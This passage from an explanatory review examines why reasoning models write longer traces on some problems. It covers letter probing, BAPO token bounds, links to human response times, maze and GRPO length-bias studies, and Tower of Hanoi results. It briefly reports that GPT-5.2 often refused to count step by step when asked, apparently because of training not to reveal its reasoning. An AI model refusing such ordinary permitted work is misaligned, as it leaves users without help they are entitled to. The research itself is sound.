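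They trained two models of about 900 million weights on the same text, one with these embeddings and one without. With the embeddings, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter at a given position, the skill needed for second-letter acronyms. Across a range of model sizes, the embeddings gave a benefit equivalent to about 8% of the computing used in training.

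So the letters helped, but five out of six answers about position were still wrong. Evidently the later layers also have to learn to pick out the right letter from the spelling in the embedding. The models were tiny by current standards and trained only briefly, so a larger model might use the same information much better.

### Stored letters and requested letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that models mainly struggle to use letter information. They asked open models with 2 to 9 billion weights how often a letter occurs in a word. The models' answers were close to chance, but probes could recover the correct count over 80% of the time in most layers. In the smaller models they examined most closely, the last layers shifted probability from the right answer to a default such as "1".

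That may overstate how much the models knew. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times, so a probe can predict high counts from length alone. In the paper's first version of a counting task, probes beat predictions based on such shortcuts in only 2 of 16 models. After a redesign removed the main shortcuts, probes beat those predictions in 14 models and were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. Datta and colleagues also selected words by their letter counts, so the same shortcut may have raised their figures.

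Acharya and colleagues give the best current picture of how models handle first letters and later ones. They studied 16 open models from seven families, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. They put each word into a question, such as "The 2nd letter of the word 'cat' is", and also into a sentence with no question about the word. Then they used probes to look for the letter at the word itself and at the end of the text, where the model would have to answer.

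The network seems to make a word's first letter available by default, but its second letter only when the prompt includes a question about it. At the end of the neutral sentence, the probes recovered about 80% of the first-letter information they had found with the question. They recovered none of the information about the letter at a stated position, even though the neutral sentence also mentioned the position.

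Models were also less reliable at naming a letter at a stated position than at naming the first letter. With three examples in the prompt, the best result was 67% for stated positions and 100% for first letters. The models' answers about stated positions were about as accurate as the probes, which suggests they had little knowledge of those letters that they weren't already using. The letter is often unavailable to a model that answers in one pass, which is a good reason to spell the word out first.

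The letter information stored with the word did not reliably increase with model size, but the information that appeared on request did, and only in the second half of the network. Larger models may therefore depend less on spelling words out, and the biggest commercial models could perhaps name most second letters directly. But outsiders can't run probes on those models, and Acharya and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering or words that were already spelled out.

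### What this view predicts

If hidden letters cause the extra tokens, acronyms made from third or fourth letters should also take more tokens than those made from first letters, and at least about as many as those made from second letters. Last letters might be a partial exception. Acharya and colleagues found that all 16 models store information about a word's last letter with the word, so a model may not always need to spell the word to find that letter.

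The gap should also shrink when the words are already spelled out, as in "c l o u d, a p p l e, t r u n k", because the model could then start at the sixth pass in the table. This prediction most clearly distinguishes the explanation from rarity, since asking for second letters is just as unusual when the words are spelled out. If the gap stayed the same, hidden letters could not be its main cause.

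The other pairs of tasks given to o1 provide a rough check on this explanation. Both versions of Pig Latin require the same letters from each word, sorting requires the same letters in either direction, and the linear functions require none. Hidden letters shouldn't make one variant harder than the other in these three pairs, and o1 used almost the same number of tokens on both variants of each. But they don't explain why o1 used far more tokens on ciphers with a shift of 12 than on those with a shift of 13, since a message has the same number of letters to decode at either shift.

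## The case that token counts follow the demands of the problem

Some problems take more steps than others, however familiar they are. Adding three numbers, for example, takes more steps than adding two. If trace length depends on the steps a problem requires, o1 used more tokens on second-letter acronyms because finding second letters takes more work, regardless of how many such acronyms it saw in training. The hidden-letter explanation is partly an example of this, since spelling out a word adds work, but the idea applies to all kinds of problems.

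Computer scientists have proved that a certain kind of idealised network can't solve some problems without a long trace. Neuroscientists and psychologists have also found that reasoning models tend to write most on the problems that take people longest.

### How much information reaches one token

Tomlinson and colleagues studied how the number of reasoning tokens a problem needs grows with input size. They used an idealised network called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, which several of them had introduced in 2025. A BAPO can do unlimited computation, but only a limited amount of information can pass from the earlier text to the token it is producing.

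The definition cuts the input in two at some position k. The part before the cut is the prefix and the part after it is the suffix. Three functions then produce the answer:

- The prefix oracle, f, reads the prefix and summarises it in a bits. It can't see the suffix, because a token in a transformer attends only to what comes before it.
- The attention function, g, uses the suffix to give every token in the prefix a score. The b tokens with the highest scores cross the cut, together with their positions. Call this set G.
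- The suffix oracle, h, receives the summary, the set G, the whole suffix and the position of the cut.

The BAPO solves a problem if

h(f(prefix), G, suffix, k) = the correct answer

for every possible cut. A problem is easy if some fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if they have to grow with the input.

It is easy to tell whether a list of bits has an odd number of ones, because a one-bit summary of the prefix ("odd so far" or "even so far") is enough. It is also easy to find the item at a given position, because the attention function can pick out that item. It is hard to tell whether a list has more ones than zeros, because the summary would need something like a running count, which takes more bits as the list gets longer.

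A trace gets round the limit, because each BAPO step can use the tokens that earlier steps wrote. To count the ones in a list, the BAPO can write down the count so far, and each new step then needs only the last count and the next bit. Earlier work had shown that any problem a computer can solve breaks down into such small steps if the trace is long enough. Tomlinson and colleagues wanted to know how long that is. They define a problem's token complexity as the number of tokens the best possible BAPO needs on the worst input of a given size, and they worked it out for three hard problems:

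| Problem | Question | Tokens needed | Tokens that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Does a list of n bits have more ones than zeros? | At least proportional to n | Proportional to n log n, using a running count |
| Triplet matching | In a list of n numbers, do any two add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number? | At least proportional to n | Proportional to n, working out the partner each number needs and looking for it |
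| Graph reachability | Does a network of n nodes and m one-way links contain a path from one given node to another? | At least proportional to m | Proportional to n², searching node by node |

The last column uses a restricted form of BAPO. Unlike real networks, an unrestricted BAPO could solve any problem by copying out its input once, since one side of the cut would then always hold a complete copy.

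A hard problem doesn't always need a long trace. The length needed depends on how many steps rely on one another or on information from all over the input, and a long question may involve few such steps. In pointer chasing, for example, each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to visit. Following k links takes only k tokens, however long the list is.

### Why a short trace must fail

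The proof for majority works by contradiction. Suppose a BAPO solves the problem with a trace that grows more slowly than the list. Tomlinson and colleagues construct two lists that have different correct answers but give the BAPO the same information at every step. The BAPO therefore produces the same trace and the same answer for both lists, so it gets one of them wrong.

The simplest case is a summary of one bit. Suppose three prefixes share a large block of bits, half zeros and half ones, and differ only in three further bits, which are 111 in the first, 110 in the second and 100 in the third. A one-bit summary has two possible values, so at least two of the prefixes must get the same summary. If those are the first two, adding the suffix 001 to both gives the first a majority of ones, with four ones and two zeros outside the shared block, but leaves the second tied at three of each.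 Similar suffixes separate the other pairs.

The BAPO could still tell the lists apart if its attention function picked one of the bits that differ. The researchers use the shared block to prevent this. They find the positions that would get the highest scores and fill them with shared bits, so that attention retrieves only information the two lists have in common. Each new reasoning token can shift attention to as many as b new positions, which they have to fill as well. A long enough list always has room for all the shared bits if the trace grows more slowly than the list, but if the trace grows in proportion to the list, the room may run out and the argument no longer works.

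The other two proofs follow the same plan, with harmless numbers or harmless links in place of the shared bits. All three assume unlimited computation, which makes the result stronger. No training method or prompt could shorten the trace below the bound, as long as the amount of information that reaches each token stays fixed.

The bound is much less useful for estimating actual token counts. The construction in the majority proof rules out only traces shorter than about n / (2^(2a+2) × b) tokens. That is one token for every 16 bits of input if a and b are both 1, and one for every 42 million bits if both are 10. Nobody knows what values would suit a real model, so the proof shows how trace length must grow on very long inputs but gives no useful minimum for a list of 100 bits.

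The length of trace a problem requires also depends on the choice of idealised network. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Bavandpour and colleagues of a different simplified transformer, whose attention selects a single token at a time. That network needs a trace proportional to the length of the input to decide whether the number of ones is odd, whereas a BAPO needs no trace.

The theory also gives no reason for second letters to need more tokens than first letters. Once a word is spelled out, finding the letter at any position is an easy problem. If the word is a single token, a BAPO can work out its spelling with no extra work, because nothing limits what it can compute from a token it has received. Any extra work that second letters cause for o1 must therefore come from extracting the letters from the token, a step the theory leaves out.

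### Token counts on hard and easy problems

Tomlinson and colleagues then gave their three hard problems to a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The inputs ranged from 5 to 101 bits, numbers or nodes. At each size, the answer was "yes" for 250 problems and "no" for 250. In the majority problems, the numbers of ones and zeros were as close as possible, such as 51 ones and 50 zeros, so a rough impression of the list didn't help.

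With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 was soon guessing as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right at the low, medium and high effort settings, and its token counts rose roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed far more tokens. On lists of 101 items, it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching, or 80 to 90 per item, and it still got only about three quarters of the larger majority problems right.

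Growth in token counts in proportion to the input is weak evidence on its own, because a model that merely copied out each list before answering would show it too. The researchers therefore also tested GPT-5.2 on problems that are easy for a BAPO. When it had to find the largest number in a list or check whether two strings of bits were the same, its token counts levelled off and its accuracy stayed near perfect, so a longer question is evidently not enough to lengthen the trace. It could do both tasks almost perfectly with no reasoning.

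A third easy problem, finding the rightmost even number, fitted the theory less well. GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens on it than on the hard problems, but the count kept rising with the length of the list. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the model was compensating for tracking positions poorly, whereas a BAPO has exact position information. Zhang and colleagues' tests on short lists point to the same weakness. Second-letter acronyms also depend on position, so they could need extra tokens for this reason even though the lookup is classed as easy in the theory.

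To find out whether the model needed its long traces, the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to write out its working in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. Writing 50 or 100 words helped, but accuracy fell as the inputs grew. With 200 words, the model was nearly perfect on triplet matching and reachability, even at size 101. The majority test failed because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total. The researchers think OpenAI may have caused the refusals by training or instructing the model not to reveal its reasoning.

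These results support the idea that a problem requires a minimum number of tokens, but they also show that models use many more. Tomlinson and colleagues take the success at 200 words as a sign that the model's hidden reasoning is quite inefficient. Their method for triplet matching writes two tokens per number, or about 200 for a list of 101 numbers, and Gemini used at least forty times as many. A token count therefore includes what the problem requires plus a surplus that depends on the model, and the surplus can be much larger than the requirement.

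### Tokens and human response times

For most problems nobody has proved a minimum trace length, so researchers need another way to measure how demanding they are. One is to time people. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote on the same problems. Their preprint covered four kinds of reasoning. The final article, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025, covered seven:

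- arithmetic written in digits
- arithmetic written in words
- syllogisms
- judging whether statements are logically consistent
- relational reasoning, such as working out an order from a set of comparisons
- intuitive judgements about causes
- the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one

Within a task, R1 tended to produce longer traces for the problems that took people longer. The average correlation was 0.57, so trace length accounted for about a third of the variation in response times within a typical task. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average trace length and average response time was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while the ARC challenge took the most of both, according to MIT News. The team found the same pattern in five other open models.

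Nobody trained R1 to match people's timing. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT News that she found the similarity more surprising because developers don't care whether their models work as people do.

The higher of the two correlations is less informative because it rests on seven data points from very different tasks. Any difference between coloured grids and small sums, such as the length of the question, could produce a high correlation. Problems within one task are much more alike, so the correlation of 0.57 among them is better evidence that trace length follows difficulty.

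### Three objections and the replies

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from the original team. Hu and Wang (2026) summarise the exchange in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* and add their own experiment. They are not neutral, since Hu wrote one of the letters.

Vankov and colleagues argued that a correlation doesn't show that longer traces help a model solve problems. If they did, changing how much the model reasons should change how often it is right. They varied the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that models wrote long traces for questions as trivial as "2 + 2 = ?". In their view, models may simply have learned templates for how much to write.

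The original team replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and increases with whatever makes arithmetic harder, such as extra digits. They said "2 + 2" shows only that a model writes a minimum amount on every problem. The reply is fair, because a fixed minimum doesn't affect which problems get longer traces, but it doesn't address the effort settings. The meaning of those results depends on whether the settings changed trace length, which Hu and Wang later measured.

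Hu's letter questioned whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produces the answer. The text might help the model produce better later tokens without describing what happens inside the network. Palod and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in 2025 with an experiment on mazes. The original team replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to reflect how demanding a problem is, and compared traces with people's reports of their own thinking, which aren't a transparent record either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct, and that the real computation probably isn't in language.

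The reply works for the human comparison, which uses only the number of tokens, not their content. It does not settle whether each token represents about the same amount of useful work. If a model can pad its trace without affecting the answer, the count will overstate that work, and a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a lot of padding.

Dujmović objected to drawing conclusions about mechanism, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons. The letter's analogy was a bird and a car, perhaps meaning that both need more time for a longer journey though they move in different ways. The original team accepted that the correlation doesn't show a shared method. They place the similarity at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns what a problem requires of any solver with limited resources, whatever steps it takes.

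This objection does little to weaken the claim that traces vary in length because problems vary in how demanding they are. The bird and the car both take longer when they have farther to go. If people and models work in different ways but slow down on the same problems, the simplest explanation is that those problems are more demanding.

### Effort settings and arithmetic

Hu and Wang tested GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort on 448 problems from six of the seven tasks. They left out ARC, which some researchers regard as a test of vision more than of reasoning in language.

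Trace length correlated positively with human response time in every task, for both models and at every setting, with within-task correlations from 0.24 to 0.91. Across the six tasks, the correlation was 0.89 at all three settings, so the strong result in the original study did not depend entirely on ARC being much harder than the other tasks.

The effort setting barely changed how well token counts matched response times, but it also barely changed the token counts themselves. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang say in their methods section that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length, and it mostly did fail. They interpret the setting as a limit on how much a model may write, and training as what determines how much it actually writes.

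Hu and Wang's statistical test was also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort had no effect on the match as if it had one, but they required a factor of three for even moderate evidence.

Vankov and colleagues' objection has the same problem. If the setting changed trace length as little in their runs of GPT-OSS-120B as it did in Hu and Wang's, there was no reason to expect accuracy to change. Settings change trace length much more in some other models, such as Tang and colleagues'. A better test would force large changes in trace length while the model did the tasks people had done.

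The arithmetic results are more informative. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, sums without a carry versus sums with one, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. They made 48 comparisons across two formats, two models and three effort settings. In 47 of them, the models used more tokens on average for the harder problems, which also took people longer. In the other, the averages were nearly equal.

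The 48 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the three settings produced nearly identical traces, so there were closer to 16 separate comparisons. Some of them also have a simpler explanation, since a third number or a second digit makes the question longer, and a model that restates the question will write more for that reason alone.

Carrying is the cleanest test, because a sum with a carry can be the same length as one without. People were reliably slower on sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, with reliably longer traces for carries in digits at all three settings. The smaller model didn't, and with both models combined the effect was too weak to be statistically reliable. Still, a fixed template for arithmetic would not produce the larger model's pattern.

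Hu and Wang also report an earlier result from Hu and colleagues, who trained models to imitate the traces of other reasoning models, a common way to make a cheaper model. The imitators still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. A model can evidently learn to produce long traces without learning equally well when a problem needs one.

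### Explaining a story

A model might learn to write more on problems whose form is usually hard, without doing more work on them. In a syllogism, the arrangement of "all", "some" and "not" is a strong clue to its difficulty. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to remove such clues by using a task where the form of the question reveals little about its difficulty.

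Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for something. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether this was because Alec jumped up in front of everyone or because Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation. Each of 120 people answered 40 of 160 such problems, and seven reasoning models answered all 160.

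People's response times correlated strongly with text length (0.67), so Arthur removed the effect of length from both the times and the token counts. The correlations between times and token counts then ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, and all were statistically significant. People's times are somewhat inconsistent, which limits how well anything could predict them. The best model's token counts explained 35% of the predictable variation.

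Models and people also tended to make mistakes on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on the questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. This makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers, which were publicly available.

A single trace was a noisy measure. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, using the randomness setting its developer recommends, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.23 to 0.32. The original PNAS study may have underestimated the match within tasks.

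A comparison with a standard model weakens the claim that reasoning training produces the match between token counts and human times. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, and Arthur told V3 to think step by step. V3's token counts had a correlation of 0.20 with human times, compared with 0.33 for R1, and the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps any model that writes out its working uses more tokens on problems that need more work.

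Arthur also gives a partial answer to Vankov and colleagues. On the one-third of questions that people found hardest, GPT-OSS-20B was right 53.8% of the time at low effort and 69.2% at high effort. On the easiest questions, high effort gave no significant advantage. Across all questions, accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%, so researchers who measured only overall accuracy could easily miss the gain.

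A correlation across problems can nevertheless hide a difference between people and models. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates recognising that a problem is hard from deciding how long to keep working on it. People tend to give up where models keep writing, so a long trace may come from an attempt that is getting nowhere. Both ways of stopping produce the same correlation with difficulty across problems, so the difference appears only in repeated attempts at the same problem. Trace length may therefore be a reasonable sign of which problems are hard without reliably showing how much work any one attempt needed.

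### Invented words

The match was much weaker in a task that depended on parts of words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used data from two experiments, each with 60 Italian speakers. In one, people saw a real word such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Invented words have no agreed meaning, so people have to rely on familiar fragments within them.

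The researchers counted the reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini used on the same questions, with two versions of the prompt. Of the eight correlations between token count and human response time, the only significant one was 0.28, for o4-mini in the first experiment. The researchers also measured difficulty by how evenly people split between the two options. By this measure, o4-mini used significantly more tokens on harder questions in the second experiment, with both prompts. R1's token counts were not significantly related to either measure in either experiment.

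Each experiment had only 50 questions. A test of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time. The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest link like the one Arthur found for R1, but it gives no sign of a strong one.

When both options were invented words, the two reasoning models agreed with individual people about half the time, no better than chance. They were probably not responding to the cues that people used, which may explain the weak match. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenisation and a shortage of Italian in the training data may be partly responsible. GPT-4o's tokeniser, for example, splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which keeps an Italian ending for small things intact. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which would mean much to an Italian reader.

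If tokenisation is the reason, people's response times are a poor guide to how demanding a letter task is for a model, because people can see a word's letters without spelling it out. Second-letter acronyms could then take o1 more work, and so more tokens, even if people found the second letters almost as easy as the first.

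## The case that trace length is a learned habit

A reasoning model could write more on hard problems without needing the extra text. In training it reads or produces many worked solutions, and it may learn how long solutions to each kind of problem tend to be. These learned lengths would match difficulty quite well on problems like those in its training data, but the match should break down on unfamiliar problems, where the model would have no suitable length to copy.

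McCoy and colleagues also argue from training data. In their account, rarity drives the extra tokens because the model has trouble with unfamiliar tasks. If trace length is a habit, the model may write more even on a task it has no trouble with.

### Mazes and empty grids

Outsiders don't know what is in a commercial model's training data, so they can't tell how familiar a problem is to the model. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) avoided this limitation in *Performative Thinking?* by training a small model from scratch on mazes.

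Each maze was a 30 by 30 grid of free cells and walls, and the model had to write a path from a start cell to a goal cell. Before the path, it wrote a trace in the style of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next. Each cell's score is the number of steps taken to reach it plus an estimate of the steps remaining, which is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. A* visits the cell with the lowest score, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

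The researchers made A* log every operation, writing "create" when it added a cell to the list and "close" when it visited one. The number of operations exactly measured a maze's difficulty, and the length of the log is proportional to that number. In their published example, the goal is four steps from the start on an empty grid. A* creates 17 cells and closes 8, and each operation takes five words and numbers, so the trace is about 125 tokens long.

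For training, they generated 500,000 mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two free cells. They used the design of a small open model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, but cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million weights. They trained the model from random weights on the A* traces and solutions, for about four passes through the data.

The model solved 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes, and its trace lengths roughly matched those of A*. The researchers then tried four other kinds of maze, with 1,000 of each. Some, like Wilson mazes, had a single route between any two cells, while others had loops and open chambers. Across all the kinds, the model's trace lengths were only loosely related to those of A*. The relation appeared only in mazes close to the training data. There was no relation for mazes made by turning 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random.

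The model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 empty grids, which should have been the easiest problems. On some, it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit without giving a path. These grids had a border of walls four cells deep, leaving 484 free cells. A* creates and closes each of these cells at most once, so a correct trace could not be much longer than 5,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it takes. They attribute the good match on Wilson mazes to approximate recall of similar traces.

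### From mazes to commercial models

The experiment shows that trace length can match difficulty closely on familiar problems and still be unrelated to it on unfamiliar ones. Researchers who test a model only on familiar kinds of problem would not notice this. This is a reason for caution about the correlations with human response times, since arithmetic and syllogisms are common in training data.

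The broader conclusion is harder to accept because the model failed 95 of the 100 empty grids. If a model can't carry out a procedure, there is no reason to expect its trace to be the right length, and the long traces may reflect only that failure. A better test would compare trace length with difficulty on unfamiliar mazes that the model solved, but five solved grids are too few for that.

The model also learned purely by imitation. It wasn't rewarded for reaching the goal, so its training didn't favour traces long enough to solve the problem over traces that only looked like A*. Palod and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the trace. But such a reward still affects length indirectly, as it did for R1-Zero. The imitation-trained models that Hu and Wang describe also matched human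 response times less well than the models they copied, which suggests that they are a poor guide to other reasoning models.

The unfamiliar mazes didn't consistently produce longer traces either. Trace lengths varied without following difficulty, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that a rare task will always take more tokens, and for o1 it often didn't.

### How reinforcement learning changes length

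The support that the maze experiment lacks has to come from models trained by reward. The clearest case of a habit that such training can create is the length bias in GRPO, DeepSeek's training algorithm, because it follows from the formula. Leaving out a safeguard that limits large changes, GRPO adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) × Σₜ rᵢₜ × Aᵢ

Here G is the number of outputs for one question, Lᵢ is the length of output i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The last factor, rᵢₜ, is the probability that the model now gives to token t of output i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the output. Each token in output i therefore has a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ, apart from the factor 1/G shared by all tokens.

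Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It replaces Lᵢ with the same constant for every output, such as the maximum length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Take a group of 16 outputs in which 4 are correct, and suppose that the constant is 5,000 tokens. The weights per token, multiplied by 10,000 to make them readable, are:

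| Output | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +34.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −11.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1.2 | −0.5 |

GRPO training favours short outputs among the correct ones and long outputs among the wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* concludes that high accuracy in training therefore makes outputs shorter and low accuracy makes them longer. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reaches the same result for hard training questions, where the bias increases length until the model solves most of them.

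A model could therefore come to write more on hard problems even if the extra text were useless, because it gets more wrong answers on hard questions and the formula penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. A model trained on letter puzzles that it mostly failed at first might learn to write at length on letter puzzles in general. That is conjecture, and the bias would start to reverse once the model solved most of the puzzles.

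How much the bias matters in practice is less clear. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, once with each version of the algorithm. With GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even when the rewards had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on test problems much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. But early in training, length rose along with reward under both versions, so the bias doesn't account for all the growth.

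Other experiments also link wrong answers to longer outputs. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when the model learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when it learned only from correct ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights wrote longer incorrect answers than correct ones under GRPO. The second result proves little on its own, because hard questions could produce both more errors and longer traces.

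*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the effect in GRPO is minor because correct and incorrect outputs roughly balance within a single training step. Liu and colleagues' runs suggest that it can still add up over many steps, at least in small models.

The bias also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source packages that implement PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all five divide by length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from the first stage of training, where every piece of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

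Developers can now avoid the problem in several ways. The DAPO algorithm divides by the total number of tokens in a group, so every token in the group counts equally. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with later work, lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that do not divide by length. The bias may well be weaker in recent models than in those of early 2025, and it is unknown whether it ever affected o1.

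### Excess tokens on easy problems

If models have learned to write a lot, they should write too much on problems that need very little. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study that used four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

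"The Illusion of Thinking" extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed in its traces and ran each one through a simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to propose wrong ones. In Tower of Hanoi puzzles with one to four disks, the later a solution appeared in the trace, the less likely it was to be correct. In one published trace, for a two-disk puzzle with a three-move solution, the model wrote out the right answer and then checked the same three moves twice. On easy puzzles, the version of the model without a reasoning trace did as well or better with fewer tokens.

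On medium puzzles the order reversed, and the model proposed wrong solutions before finding the right one late in the trace. The extra text was therefore at least part of a successful search. A model can have a habit of rechecking and still do useful work, but the habit is clear only on easy problems.

Part of the habit is the use of particular words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined 6,023 responses for words of hesitation and reflection such as "wait" and "but". The average response had 106 of them, and over a third were "wait". When Liu and colleagues gave 500 math problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, it already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used such language more often, but the responses that contained it were not reliably more accurate.

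### Adding two tasks together

Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on one question and 2,000 on an unrelated one. If token use matches the work required, answering both in a single prompt should take about 3,000. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*.

The researchers define a problem's complexity as the smallest number of basic steps that solves it, and propose that an ideal model's average trace length would be proportional to this number. Nobody can calculate the number for most real problems. But the researchers proved that average trace length is proportional to complexity if it never falls as problems require more steps, and if the average for a combination of independent questions equals the sum of their separate averages. The proof assumes that there are enough independent questions of each complexity.

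The proof uses the first property to define f(n), the trace length shared by all problems with n steps. Three separate two-step questions have six steps in total, as do two three-step questions, so the second property gives 3 × f(2) = f(6) = 2 × f(3). Dividing by 6 gives f(2)/2 = f(3)/3. The same argument works for any two numbers of steps, so the number of tokens per step is always the same.

To test the first property, the researchers wrote 40 questions about mathematics, science, language and code, each in 30 versions that repeat the same operation 1 to 30 times. They tested 11 models, mostly small open ones. For ten of them, average trace length rose with the number of steps, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. The exception was a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Its overall correlation was 0.875, but on language questions its traces tended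 to get shorter as the steps increased (−0.35).

The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* made the study better known, but its headline is nearly the reverse of this result. The headline rests on an example in which R1 used 1,197 tokens to square a number and 817 to compute a sum and square it. R1 was right 38% of the time on the first task and 50% on the second. If the researchers took eight samples of each, as they did in their main tests, those scores differ by one correct answer.

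None of the models passed the second test. The researchers joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems from different subjects and compared the length of the joint trace with the sum of the two separate ones. The average gap was between 32% and 53% of the average sum. Trace length varies from run to run, so some gap would appear by chance, but chance would produce errors in both directions, and in most pairs the joint trace was shorter than the sum.

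Fixed overhead could explain part of this. If a model writes a fixed amount on every prompt to restate the task and check the result, two separate prompts include that amount twice and a joint prompt includes it once. Zhang and colleagues assume that this overhead is small, but the critics of the PNAS study found long traces even for "2 + 2", which is some reason to doubt that assumption.

Overhead can't explain the most extreme cases, though. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight model used an average of 2,177 tokens on a question about choosing cookies and 3,547 on one about dividing polynomials, and it always got both right. When given the two questions together, it used only 732 tokens, even though the work was no easier, and it answered both correctly only a quarter of the time. The model may have learned how much text usually follows a prompt, and most prompts in its training contained one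 question.

Another experiment shows how easily training can change these lengths. The researchers had a larger model answer each question and each pair eight times. From the correct answers, they picked one trace for each question and one for the pair, choosing the combination in which the pair's trace was closest in length to the other two combined. They then trained four small models on about 3,900 of these examples. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the average gap fell from 53% to 31%, and the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 47.6% to 52.4%. Training on randomly chosen correct traces from the larger model raised the score only to 49.3%. On the cookie and polynomial pair, the retrained model used 4,300 tokens and was right 87.5% of the time.

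A few thousand examples were enough to change how much a model writes, as we would expect if trace length is a learned habit. But accuracy also improved when trace length more closely matched the work a problem required, so length had some bearing on performance.

### Shorter traces near the point of failure

Shojaee and colleagues found that the traces of five reasoning models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, grew with the size of a puzzle only up to a point. Near the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero, the traces began to get shorter, with the largest drop in o3-mini and the smallest in Claude. Most of the traces were far below the length limit, which was 64,000 tokens for Claude and R1. If trace length followed the demands of a problem, the traces would have kept growing with the puzzle until they reached that limit.

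The paper caused a public dispute, mainly about whether the failures showed that models can't reason. For trace length, the important question is why the models stopped early.

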